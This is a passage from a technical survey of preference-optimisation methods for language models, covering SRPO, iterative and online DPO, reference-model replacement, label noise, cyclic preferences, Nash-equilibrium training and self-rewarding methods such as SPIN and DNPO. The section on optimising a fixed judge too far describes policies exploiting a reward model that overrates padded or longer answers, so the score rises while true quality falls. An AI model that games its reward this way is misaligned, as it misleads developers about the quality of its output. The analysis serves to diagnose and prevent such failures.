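$$\pi_\dagger^*(y' \mid y, x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid y, x)\; e^{\,P(y' \text{ beats } y)/\beta}}{Z(y,x)}$$

Here $Z(y,x)$ is the average of $e^{P(y' \text{ beats } y)/\beta}$ over the reference model's revisions of $y$. It is large if the reference model often clearly improves on $y$, so it measures how much room for improvement $y$ has.

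Substituting this solution, the reviser's part of the objective becomes $\beta \log Z(y,x)$. The generator must minimise the average of this quantity plus its own KL penalty, and the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(y,x)}$$

Neither formula contains the behaviour policy. For A, B and C, with $\beta = 1$ and a reference that gives all three responses equal probability, the results are:

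| Answer | $Z$ | Generator's probability | Most likely revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.56 | 0.355 | C |
| B | 2.15 | 0.257 | A |
| C | 1.43 | 0.388 | C |

The generator favours C because C has the least room for improvement, regardless of how often each response appears in the data. The most likely revision of B is A, which in the invented story means correcting the typo. At $\beta = 0.1$, the generator's probability for C rises to 0.87.

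A direct search for this optimum would require two models to compete during training. Choi and colleagues avoid that in the same way as the DPO and IPO derivations, by expressing preferences through the policies' own probabilities. Let $g(y)$ be the generator's gain in log-probability over the reference for $y$, and $u(y' \mid y)$ the reviser's gain for $y'$ as a revision of $y$. Taking logarithms of the two solutions and eliminating $Z$ gives

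$$P(y' \text{ beats } y) = \beta\,\big[u(y' \mid y) - g(y) - c\big]$$

with the same constant $c$ for every response to the prompt. Exchanging $y$ and $y'$ gives a second equation. Subtracting it removes the constant, and because the two probabilities of winning add up to 1, the result is

$$2P(y' \text{ beats } y) - 1 = \beta\,\big[u(y' \mid y) - u(y \mid y') + g(y') - g(y)\big]$$

As in IPO, a squared loss can use the recorded label in place of the unknown probability. If $y'$ is the chosen response, the left-hand side becomes 1, and the joint loss is

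$$L_{\text{joint}} = \Big(\beta\,\big[u(y_w \mid y_l) - u(y_l \mid y_w) + g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big] - 1\Big)^2$$

Choi and colleagues' formula for the expected joint loss has the two generator terms in the wrong order, but the formula for training on samples is correct.

A separate loss trains the reviser alone. A response is equally good as itself, so its probability of beating itself is one half. Comparing this case with a real revision gives

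$$L_{\text{rev}} = \Big(\beta\,\big[u(y_w \mid y_l) - u(y_l \mid y_l)\big] - \tfrac12\Big)^2 + \Big(\beta\,\big[u(y_w \mid y_w) - u(y_l \mid y_w)\big] - \tfrac12\Big)^2$$

This trains the reviser to replace a rejected response with the chosen one and to leave a chosen response alone. The full loss is $(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{joint}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{rev}}$. A single network fills both roles, and its prompt includes the earlier answer when it acts as the reviser. Training computes six response probabilities per pair, compared with two for DPO, but it needs no reward model and generates no new text.

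### Whether SRPO is independent of the dataset

Choi and colleagues describe SRPO as completely robust to changes in the behaviour policy. In theory, this is true of the optimum under conditions that language-model training doesn't meet.

The behaviour policy must sometimes write every possible response, since the data contain no information about comparisons that never occur. The dataset must also be large enough to measure the rare comparisons. When B is oversampled, about 450 of the 10,000 simulated pairs compare A with C, and Choi and colleagues note that this is why SRPO's policies on the two datasets differ slightly. For real text, nearly every possible comparison is missing, so the network has to extrapolate, as it does in DPO.

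The model must also be able to fit all the preferences exactly. If it can't, minimising the squared loss gives a compromise weighted towards the most frequent pairs, and the optimum depends on the behaviour policy again. This failure is less likely than in DPO, because the reviser can represent preferences that no single set of rewards could. But it can still happen, because one network of limited size has to serve as both generator and reviser.

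The theorem allows any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, but only values strictly between 0 and 1 determine the generator. At $\alpha = 1$, the generator doesn't appear in the loss. At $\alpha = 0$, any generator can reach the minimum, because the reviser can adjust its probabilities to compensate. Choi and colleagues used $\alpha = 0$ in the three-response simulation, so SRPO's stable choice of C depended partly on the starting point and the optimiser.

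Even under ideal conditions, SRPO's optimum depends on the reference model instead of the behaviour policy, because $Z$ depends on which revisions the reference model would write. For example, if the reference reviser writes B 70% of the time and A and C 15% each, whatever answer it is revising, the generator's optimum at $\beta = 1$ becomes 0.384 for A, 0.258 for B and 0.358 for C. The most likely answer changes from C to A, as it did for IPO. A smaller $\beta$ reduces this effect by giving more weight to the best available revisions. At $\beta = 0.1$, C is again the most likely answer, with 84%.

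Developers often fine-tune the reference on the chosen responses from the same dataset. Changing the behaviour policy then also changes the reference, and therefore SRPO's optimum. Keeping the reference fixed when comparing datasets would separate the effect of the behaviour policy from that of the reference.

Huang and colleagues prove that when preferences need not follow the Bradley-Terry model, no offline method can guarantee good results from data that cover only the best policy. The theorem concerns a different goal from SRPO's, finding a policy that no other policy beats on average, so it doesn't contradict SRPO's derivation. But it does show that broad coverage matters more without the Bradley-Terry assumption.

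SRPO does not correct wrong labels either. Random flips act like a larger $\beta$, as they do in IPO. If labellers consistently prefer longer answers, the reviser learns to lengthen answers and could lengthen them further with each revision.

### SRPO's results on summaries and chat

Choi and colleagues first tested SRPO on summaries. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on human-written TL;DR summaries of Reddit posts, then trained it on 93,000 human-labelled pairs with SRPO, DPO or IPO. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones for 1,024 Reddit posts and 1,024 news articles from XSum, which was not used in training. Each model could revise its summary several times.

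On the Reddit posts, the methods differed less than on the news articles, and SRPO did best after four revisions. On XSum, its win rate reached about 90% after five. Choi and colleagues report the following lead over DPO on XSum:

| Revisions | SRPO's lead over DPO (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 12.1 |
| 2 | 13.0 |
| 3 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 14.6 |
| 5 | 15.2 |
| 6 | 14.9 |

About two thirds of the largest lead existed before any revision. Models trained with DPO and IPO did not improve their own summaries by revising them, which is unsurprising because they were not trained to revise.

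This experiment does not test the main claim about the behaviour policy. It changes the kind of text the model has to summarise, while the theory concerns who wrote the training responses. A direct test would train models with each method on two sets of pairs that have the same prompts and labellers but different response writers, and compare the resulting policies.

The comparison with DPO also has weaknesses. DPO used standard settings, with a $\beta$ ten times larger than SRPO's, and the win rates were not adjusted for length. Choi and colleagues may also have matched some of their sample summaries to the wrong article. The summaries they attribute to DPO and IPO for an article about tributes on graves in Wales both describe an unrelated court case about speeding points, and two separately trained models are unlikely to invent the same story. If the same mix-up affected the scoring, it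 would have lowered the baselines' win rates, though DPO still won about three quarters of its comparisons.

Across values of $\alpha$, training with the reviser's loss alone did almost as well as the best combination, while the joint loss alone did worse. Since the reviser's loss doesn't contain the generator, most of the improvement must come from learning to revise and from the effect of that training on the shared network. The formula for the robust generator may explain little of the improvement.

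The second experiment is closer to ordinary chat training on other models' responses. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on 53,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, then trained it on the 64,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, whose responses come from various chatbots. This time they tuned $\beta$ and the learning rate for every method. GPT-4o judged responses to the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. After one revision, SRPO won 56% of comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat version of the model, but further revisions made the results worse.

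Direct comparisons measured SRPO's win rates. RPO is DPO with a supervised term on the chosen responses, similar to the remedy described above.

| Opponent | No revision | One revision by each model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 53.7% | 67.5% |
| IPO | 51.1% | 57.5% |
| RPO | 51.3% | 58.3% |
| SimPO | 63.1% | 74.9% |

With 500 prompts, the margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points, so without revision SRPO clearly beats only SimPO. Its larger leads after one revision overstate its advantage, because the other models had to revise without being trained to and might have done better with their first answers.

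Revision also takes more compute at inference. With five revisions, the model writes six responses to each prompt, and its input for each one after the first includes the previous response. A fairer baseline would give DPO the same amount of compute, for example by sampling six responses and using a reward model to pick the best.

### Using another model's data in practice

A developer can check for a mismatch before training by comparing the model's log-probability per token on the dataset's responses with that on its own. If the dataset's responses are far less probable, the labels apply to text that the model rarely writes. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses will help if the model should learn to write like that. Otherwise, it is better to find or label responses closer to the model's own.

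During training, it helps to track the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses separately, as well as the margin between them. If the chosen responses become much less probable, someone should read new samples from the policy, because the loss doesn't measure the quality of the responses replacing them. A larger $\beta$, earlier stopping and a supervised term are easy remedies to try first. χPO and SRPO have better theoretical support, but it rests on assumptions that a downloaded dataset usually violates.

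Hu and colleagues note several reasons to still train offline: it is simpler and suits prototypes and small budgets, many experiments favouring online training tested only DPO or similar losses, and iterative training uses offline losses within each round. But if the dataset contains nothing like the model's own responses, changing the loss cannot supply the missing comparisons, so the model has to write some responses and a judge has to label them.

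## Training in rounds on fresh samples with an outside judge

Iterative training obtains the missing comparisons by alternating between writing responses and learning from them. With DPO, a round has these steps:

1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt.
2. A judge outside the policy scores them.
3. The training code selects a chosen and a rejected response for each prompt.
4. DPO trains the policy on these pairs, often for a single pass.
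5. The developer keeps the old reference policy or replaces it with the new policy.
6. The next round begins with responses from the new policy.

### How many responses to sample

Sampling more responses improves the best one, but with diminishing returns. If quality follows a bell curve and the judge is perfect, the best of two responses averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of eight 1.42, and the best of 64 only 2.34. The gain is smaller when the judge makes errors. If half the variance in its scores is error, the top-scoring response of eight averages only 1.0 standard deviation above the mean.

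For tasks with checkable answers, a pair needs one correct and one incorrect response. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, the chance of getting both kinds is 18% with two samples and 57% with eight. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, skip prompts whose responses are all correct or all incorrect, which removed about half the maths prompts in one of their runs.

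### Which responses to pair

Researchers usually pair the best response with the worst, partly because a judge is less likely to get the order wrong when the gap in quality is wide. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested whether the gap itself matters. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different combinations. Before training, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.7%.

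| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response from high to worst added 2.9. In a separate test that held the chosen responses fixed, widening the gap to the rejected ones added 0.8 to 1.4 points. So pairing the best response with the worst is a sensible default mainly because it uses the best response. Pan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which pairing the best response with a random one worked about as well.

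They also derive DPO's optimum when the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Some changes to the rejected responses hardly matter because, where $\pi_w$ is already tiny, the ratio in the formula stays close to zero for a wide range of values of $\pi_l$. But the two distributions enter the formula symmetrically, so the claim that chosen responses matter more depends on the experiments.

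### Pairs with one fresh response

A cheaper option is to keep good chosen responses from an existing dataset and have the policy write only the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues show that this is close to ordinary supervised fine-tuning. When margins are near zero, every pair has a weight of about one half, so the average update is proportional to the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ minus the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. If the rejected responses come from the current policy, the second average is zero:

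$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$$

The remaining term is the supervised update on the chosen responses. In the experiment, this form of online DPO reached a win rate of 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8% for supervised fine-tuning on the same responses.

Making fresh rejected responses 10% of an offline dataset raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were high-quality, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Increasing the share to 20% brought no further gain.

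*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does the reverse, using existing responses as the rejected ones and fresh samples as the chosen ones. The data are conversations between users and ChatGPT. GPT-4 labelled about 12% of them as showing dissatisfaction and 5% as showing satisfaction, so dissatisfaction is the more common signal. The reply that a user disliked becomes the rejected response. The policy then reads the conversation, including the complaint, and writes a new reply, which becomes the chosen response without any check that it is better.

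By the identity above, chosen responses sampled from the current policy in the ordinary way would contribute nothing to the initial average update, leaving only the push away from the disliked replies. DRIFT's samples differ because DRIFT gives the policy the complaint. But a version without the complaint did nearly as well, so much of the benefit may come from the push away from the disliked replies.

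On WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users, two rounds of DRIFT raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 48.7 to 51.7 and the 14B model's from 55.1 to 58.3. Iterative DPO, which used fresh samples for both responses and also had no judge in this experiment, lowered both scores on the same data. When Wang and colleagues trained the 7B model for five rounds, performance peaked in the fourth round with DRIFT and in the first with iterative DPO.

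Wang and colleagues claim that DRIFT does best on every metric, but on a smaller dataset iterative DPO gave the 14B model a higher length-controlled win rate than DRIFT did (47.3% against 45.4%). User complaints need some filtering, since a user may dislike a reply because it was accurate or because it refused a dangerous request. Wang and colleagues did not find an increase in toxic output or in successful attempts to bypass the model's safety training.

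### How often to draw new samples

Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different intervals between updates to the model that generated the responses. The offline run sampled all its responses from the initial model, so another model's writing style did not affect it. Semi-online runs updated the sampling model every 5, 10 or 100 training steps, and online runs updated it at every step.

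They also tested group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that needs no value function. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and calculates each response's advantage as its reward minus the group's average reward.

A program checked the maths answers, and a reward model scored the chat responses. GPT-4o judged the chat benchmarks:

| Method | Steps between updates of the sampling model | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
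|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 47.4% | 32.0% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | Never updated | 53.7% | 39.4% | 38.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 58.5% | 49.8% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 62.8% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 59.1% | 54.3% |

Fresh samples clearly helped, but in maths, updating every 100 steps worked as well as updating at every step. Chat training was unstable at that interval but worked well with updates every 10 steps, although its Arena-Hard score was lower than online DPO's. That difference almost disappeared with an older GPT-4 as the judge. Longer intervals make it easier to generate responses in parallel with training, which saves time when generation is the slow part.

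The two methods did not use the same number of labels. The chat runs used 1,000 prompts for 1,500 steps of 32 prompts each, or about 48 passes. Offline DPO repeated the same pairs on each pass, while online DPO formed new ones. Some of the large gap in chat may therefore come from online DPO having many more labelled pairs. The comparison is still fair in practice when a reward model provides the labels, because they are cheap, but not when people provide them.

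These results also clarify a dispute from 2024, when several papers found that PPO outperformed DPO. PPO was usually online and DPO offline, so those comparisons changed both the loss and the source of the responses. Lanchantin and colleagues found only small differences between online DPO and online GRPO, a close relative of PPO.

### Keeping or replacing the reference

Replacing the reference weakens the KL penalty over time. Suppose every round reaches its optimum and the rewards stay the same. Each round then multiplies a response's weight by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, and after $T$ rounds the policy is

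$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{T r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Three rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ then have the same effect as one round at $\beta = 0.033$. If the reference stays fixed, every round has the same optimum, and later rounds only improve the reward estimates for responses the current policy generates.

For maths tasks, Lanchantin and colleagues replaced the reference model whenever they updated the sampling model, but for chat they kept the original reference. Keeping the original in maths made a sudden collapse in response length more likely. Short answers were more often correct at the start, and the unstable runs ended up producing extremely short ones. The two tasks also used different values of $\beta$ (0.1 for maths and 0.01 for chat), so the results don't establish a general rule. But a developer who replaces the reference should take the number of rounds into account when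 choosing $\beta$.

### Older data and rare responses

Pairs from earlier rounds need no new labels, and they include mistakes that no longer appear in the policy's own samples. But they are less informative about its current responses. Old pairs are easier to reuse with a fixed reference. If the reference has changed, the developer must recompute the old responses' log-probabilities under it, and training on an old pair counts its label twice because the new reference already reflects that label.

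Fresh samples don't solve every coverage problem, because they rarely include responses that are very unlikely under the policy. If the policy produces an excellent answer once in a million attempts, drawing eight samples in each of three rounds has a 0.0024% chance of finding it. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that on some problems, a standard iterative method needs exponentially more samples as $1/\beta$ grows.

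Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), an extension of online DPO, addresses this by comparing a response from the current policy with one from the reference. It also adds a term to the loss that makes the reference's responses less likely, which leaves more probability for responses that neither model has produced. An easier way to find rare good answers is to include responses from a stronger model or from people.

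### Optimising a fixed judge too far

A reward model that is accurate in the first round can mislead the policy later, because training seeks out the responses it overrates. Suppose that the initial policy writes ordinary answers 70% of the time, good answers 29% and padded answers 1%. Only the good answers have any value, which is 1. The reward model correctly gives ordinary answers 0 and good answers 1, but it gives padded answers 1.5. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a new reference after every round, the optimal policies have these averages:

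| Round | Reward model's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 1.42 | 0.16 |

The score keeps rising, but quality falls from the third round onwards. If the reference were fixed, the policy would stay at the values for round 1.

More generally, let $R$ be the reward model's score, $r$ the true quality and $t = 1/\beta$ the strength of optimisation. Differentiating the average quality of the optimal policy gives

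$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}(r, R)$$

Quality improves only while the higher-scoring responses among those the policy currently writes tend to be better. Once ordinary answers have become rare, most of the remaining differences in score are between good answers and padded ones, which score higher, so the covariance between score and quality becomes negative.

The experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues show some signs of this. Chat responses grew longer during online training because the reward model scored longer responses higher. Training on chat alone raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.0% to 62.8%, but accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Some of that drop may be ordinary forgetting. Training on both chat and maths problems with checked answers raised accuracy on Math500 to 57.3% and the win rate to 65.6%.

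Adding prompts whose answers a program can check is a good safeguard. For other tasks, people can label samples from the latest policy, and the developer can retrain the reward model on those labels, as Meta did for its chat model. A larger $\beta$ or fewer rounds will limit the damage in the meantime. Choosing the checkpoint that the training reward model scores highest gives no protection. Lanchantin and colleagues adjusted that score for length before choosing, which helps only with that known bias.

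### Label errors over several rounds

Replacing the reference can also make label errors harder to undo. If wrong labels raise the probability of a poor response in the first round, the next round starts from that policy, and its KL penalty discourages correcting the error. Independent errors partly cancel, so over $T$ rounds they grow roughly with $\sqrt{T}$, while the correct signal grows with $T$. But once the policy nearly always prefers the better response, a stronger signal adds little, while the errors can keep growing.

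Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's helpfulness data. A 13-billion-parameter reward model labelled the new samples, and in each of three rounds Fu and Xue flipped each label with a fixed probability. Each round's policy became the reference for the next. GPT-4.1-nano compared the resulting responses with the supervised model's.

Their remedy, TPMM-DPO, uses a different reference. It averages the parameters of the starting model and the policies from all rounds so far:

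$$\theta_{\text{ref}} = \sum_t a_t\, \theta_t, \qquad a_t \ge 0, \quad \sum_t a_t = 1$$

The models stay frozen while training finds the weights $a_t$ that make the averaged model favour the chosen responses most strongly. An entropy bonus discourages it from putting all the weight on one model. The win rates after rounds 1, 2 and 3 were:

| Labels flipped | Iterative DPO | TPMM-DPO |
|---|---|---|
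| 0% | 58.2%, 62.0%, 63.9% | 58.2%, 66.1%, 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8%, 61.5%, 59.7% | 56.8%, 62.9%, 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0%, 55.4%, 53.2% | 53.0%, 57.4%, 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6%, 50.1%, 49.0% | 50.6%, 51.3%, 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2%, 46.7%, 42.8% | 49.2%, 48.5%, 46.4% |

Fu and Xue cite the fall from 49.2% to 42.8% as evidence that noise accumulates, but a method that learns correctly from these labels should get worse every round, because 70% of them are flipped and so most mark the worse response as preferred. The results with 10% and 30% of labels flipped are a fairer test. In both, iterative DPO improved in the second round and lost about two points in the third, which is a small change for a test set of 1,000 prompts. A second test set with different prompts provides stronger evidence. On it, the win rate with 10% of labels flipped fell from 57.4% to 51.1% in the third round.

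The average score from the reward model that had labelled the data also fell, from 0.621 to 0.589. Over-optimisation of the reward model would have raised this score, so it does not explain the decline. Flipped labels or unstable training are more likely causes.

In the third round, merging helped by 6.9 points without flips and by 8.7 points at a flip rate of 10%, so most of its benefit is probably not specific to noise. Merging may help because the averaged reference stays closer to the starting model, which keeps the KL penalty stronger. Keeping the starting model as the reference throughout would test this, but Fu and Xue do not report such a run.

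The learned weights seem to matter. With 10% of labels flipped, they gave a win rate of 68.4%, compared with 63.7% for a simple average. Without the entropy bonus, nearly all the weight went to a single model and the win rate was 63.0%. Robust DPO reached 65.9% without merging, so a corrected loss is the easier remedy to try first when the flip rate is known.

### Preferences that form a cycle

Training can cycle among the same answers even when the labels are fresh and accurate. Suppose three users rank three answers, called rock, paper and scissors. The first user's order is rock, scissors, paper; the second's is scissors, paper, rock; and the third's is paper, rock, scissors. Each user is consistent, but a different two of the three make up each majority, which prefers rock to scissors, scissors to paper, and paper to rock.

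Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse what iterative IPO does with such preferences. Each round starts from IPO's optimum, in which a response's reward is its probability of beating a response from the data. If the reference and the data both depend on the current policy $\pi_t$, the next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\, e^{P(y \text{ beats } \mu_t)/\beta}, \qquad \mu_t = \lambda \pi_t + (1-\lambda)\pi_0$$

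Here $\alpha$ sets how closely the reference follows the policy, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for full replacement. The share of fresh samples is $\lambda$, and the rest come from a fixed distribution $\pi_0$. (The paper uses the symbol $\beta$ for the reciprocal of the $\beta$ here.)

With $\beta = 0.1$, full replacement and only fresh samples, a small initial preference for rock develops as follows:

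| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 23% | 51% | 27% |
| 6 | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| 9 | 89% | 6% | 5% |

At first rock is common, so paper wins most often and becomes the favourite. Scissors then beats paper, and rock beats scissors. The swings grow, and by round 11 paper leads again. The developer would see new policies repeatedly beat their predecessors without any lasting improvement.

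When each response beats the next with probability $\frac12 + a$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_0$ are uniform, Chen and colleagues show that the equal mixture is unstable if

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2 \lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1$$

The two terms correspond to two effects on a small deviation from the equal mixture. Each round retains a fraction $\alpha$ of the deviation and adds a second part, at a right angle to it, whose relative size is $a\lambda/(\sqrt{3}\,\beta)$. By Pythagoras, the deviation grows if the squares of these two numbers add up to more than 1. For the three users above, $a = 1/6$, and the smallest stable values of $\beta$ are:

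| Reference | All samples fresh | Half the samples fresh |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ($\alpha = 0$) | 0.096 | 0.048 |
| Follows halfway ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 0.111 | 0.056 |
| Follows closely ($\alpha = 0.9$) | 0.221 | 0.110 |
| Replaced every round ($\alpha = 1$) | None | None |

Keeping some influence from a fixed reference is essential, and mixing in older data allows a smaller $\beta$. For preferences of any shape, Chen and colleagues prove that training converges if

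$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\big\| P - \tfrac12 \big\| < 1$$

where $P$ is the table of win probabilities and the double bars denote its largest singular value after subtracting one half from every entry. This condition is stricter than necessary. In the example with a fixed reference and only fresh samples, it requires $\beta$ to be above 0.144 instead of 0.096.

When people agree on a clear order, the opposite problem occurs, and full replacement eventually puts all the probability on the top response. With a partly fixed reference, the long-run effect is the same as multiplying $\beta$ by $1-\alpha$, so $\alpha = 0.9$ makes the KL penalty ten times weaker. Concentrating probability in this way is harmless for a question with one right answer but undesirable for a request for story ideas.

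Chen and colleagues simulated both effects with sets of four responses from HelpSteer, but trained no language models. Of these sets, 118 were cyclic and 4,924 had a strong consistent order. They compared each pair of responses on a randomly chosen quality, such as correctness or verbosity, and this random choice can create cycles by itself. The counts therefore don't measure how common cycles are in people's overall judgments.

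### Training towards a Nash equilibrium

Game-based methods replace the goal of a highest-scoring response with that of a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies answer the same prompt and a judge picks the winner. In rock-paper-scissors it is the equal mixture, because always playing rock loses to paper two thirds of the time. With a KL penalty for each player, the problem becomes

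$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The game is symmetric, so a single policy can train against itself. The simplest approach sets each response's reward to its win rate against the current policy, then multiplies the response's probability by the exponential of that reward. This is the same update that cycled above, so the average of the policies from all rounds is guaranteed to converge if the steps are small enough, but the last policy is not. Nash-MD mixes each policy with the reference before updating it, which makes the last policy converge too.

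*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) implements this idea in batches of ordinary training. In each round, the policy writes several responses, GPT-4 scores them along with responses of its own, and the policy is trained with a loss similar to DPO's on pairs whose scores are far apart. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 7% to 33%. But a model related to GPT-4 judged the benchmark, and GPT-4 itself supplied both the labels and some of the chosen responses, so much of the gain may come from imitating a stronger model rather than from the game.

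Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO) avoids estimating win rates for individual responses. Let $\eta$ be the step size. The target for the next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}\, e^{\eta P(y \text{ beats } \pi_t)}$$

The target includes the reference raised to an exponent, so every round keeps part of the reference, as in Nash-MD. The steps used to derive IPO also turn this target into a squared loss on ordinary preference pairs.

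Nan and colleagues compared INPO with XPO and with their own method, DENPO, which adds a supervised term on the policy's own samples and looks for opponents that expose its weaknesses. Each method trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 prompts, and the results are averages over three runs. GPT-4 Turbo judged AlpacaEval 2 and GPT-4o mini judged Arena-Hard:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
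|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 28.6% | 36.4% |
| XPO | 40.8% | 45.3% |
| INPO, default step size | 45.8% | 50.8% |
| INPO, step size eight times larger | 26.8% | 17.7% |
| DENPO, default step size | 44.3% | 50.7% |
| DENPO, step size eight times larger | 47.9% | 55.1% |

INPO did better than XPO at its default step size but fell below the initial model at the largest one. DENPO tolerated large steps, although its best result on AlpacaEval 2 was only about two points above INPO's. The training labels came from a reward model that gave each response a single score. Such scores cannot produce cyclic preferences, so none of these gains came from handling them. Testing whether handling them helps would require a judge that compares responses directly, as well as prompts on which its choices form cycles.

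## Letting the model judge its own samples

Every loop described so far needs an outside judge to label each new batch. Self-rewarding methods instead have the policy rate its own samples, or use a score computed from its probabilities. It isn't obvious what a model can learn from labels it produced itself.

### What a model can learn without outside labels

A model may recognise a good answer more reliably than it produces one. For example, checking a proposed root of an equation takes a single substitution, while finding the root takes several steps. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$. It writes two answers and, if exactly one is correct, rates that one higher with probability $a$. The answer it rates higher is then correct with probability

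$$p + 2p(1-p)\left(a - \tfrac12\right)$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $a = 0.7$ this is 60%, and training on the model's choices can raise the policy's accuracy towards that figure. There is no gain if the model judges no better than chance ($a = 0.5$) or never writes a correct answer ($p = 0$).

Training can also shift probability towards the answers the model already gives most often. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and three wrong ones 20% each, concentrating on the most common answer makes it always right. But if one wrong answer has 40% and the right one 35%, the same process makes it always wrong. Neither mechanism adds facts, so a model cannot learn the date of a treaty by rating its own guesses if that date never appeared in its training data.

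Most of these methods do take in some outside information, but at different points:

| Method | What decides the label | Outside information |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN | A human answer always beats the model's | The human answers |
| Self-Rewarding Language Models | The model, prompted as a judge | Examples of good judging |
| DICE | DPO's implicit reward | Earlier preference pairs |
| Log-probability | The model's confidence in each answer | None |

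### Human answers against the model's own

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a method from 2024, needs only a dataset of prompts with human answers:

1. The policy writes its own answer to each prompt.
2. The training code labels the human answer as chosen and the policy's answer as rejected.
3. DPO trains the policy on these pairs, with the current policy as the reference.
4. The new policy writes the next set of rejected answers.

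The rejected answers come from the current policy, so the average update at the start of each round is the supervised update on the human answers, as the previous section showed. The policy has usually already trained on those answers, so it may have little left to learn from them.

Yang, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization* that SPIN soon stops improving models. On six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, Zephyr-7B's average accuracy was 58.7% before SPIN and 59.6%, 59.0% and 58.6% after the first three rounds. Llama-3.2-3B started at 51.4% and stayed between 51.6% and 51.9% for four rounds.

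They give two reasons. GPT-4o-mini rated about 30% of the model's answers as equal to or better than the human ones, so SPIN's fixed labels are often wrong or arbitrary. The model's answers also hardly changed between rounds after the first. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a large initial margin that weakens the gradient, but that explanation is inconsistent with their loss. Each round starts with the policy equal to the reference, so every pair starts with a weight of one half. The large gap they observed is between the raw log-probabilities of the two answers.

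Dynamic noise preference optimisation (DNPO) changes both the labels and the loss. An outside judge, GPT-4o-mini, scores the two answers to each prompt, and the higher-scoring one becomes the chosen response. DNPO also adds random noise to the reference model's token scores for the rejected answer, and trains the size of the noise to make the margin smaller. If the noise lowers the reference log-probability of a rejected answer by 10 units at $\beta = 0.1$, the pair starts with a margin of −1 and a weight of 0.73 instead of 0.5. The policy must then separate the two answers further before the weight declines.

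Three rounds of DNPO, starting from the first SPIN round, raised Zephyr's average accuracy to 61.2% and Llama's to 52.8%. In the last round, DNPO's answers won 57.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini, and SPIN's won 28.1%. GPT-4o-mini had also labelled DNPO's training data, so the benchmark scores are better evidence.

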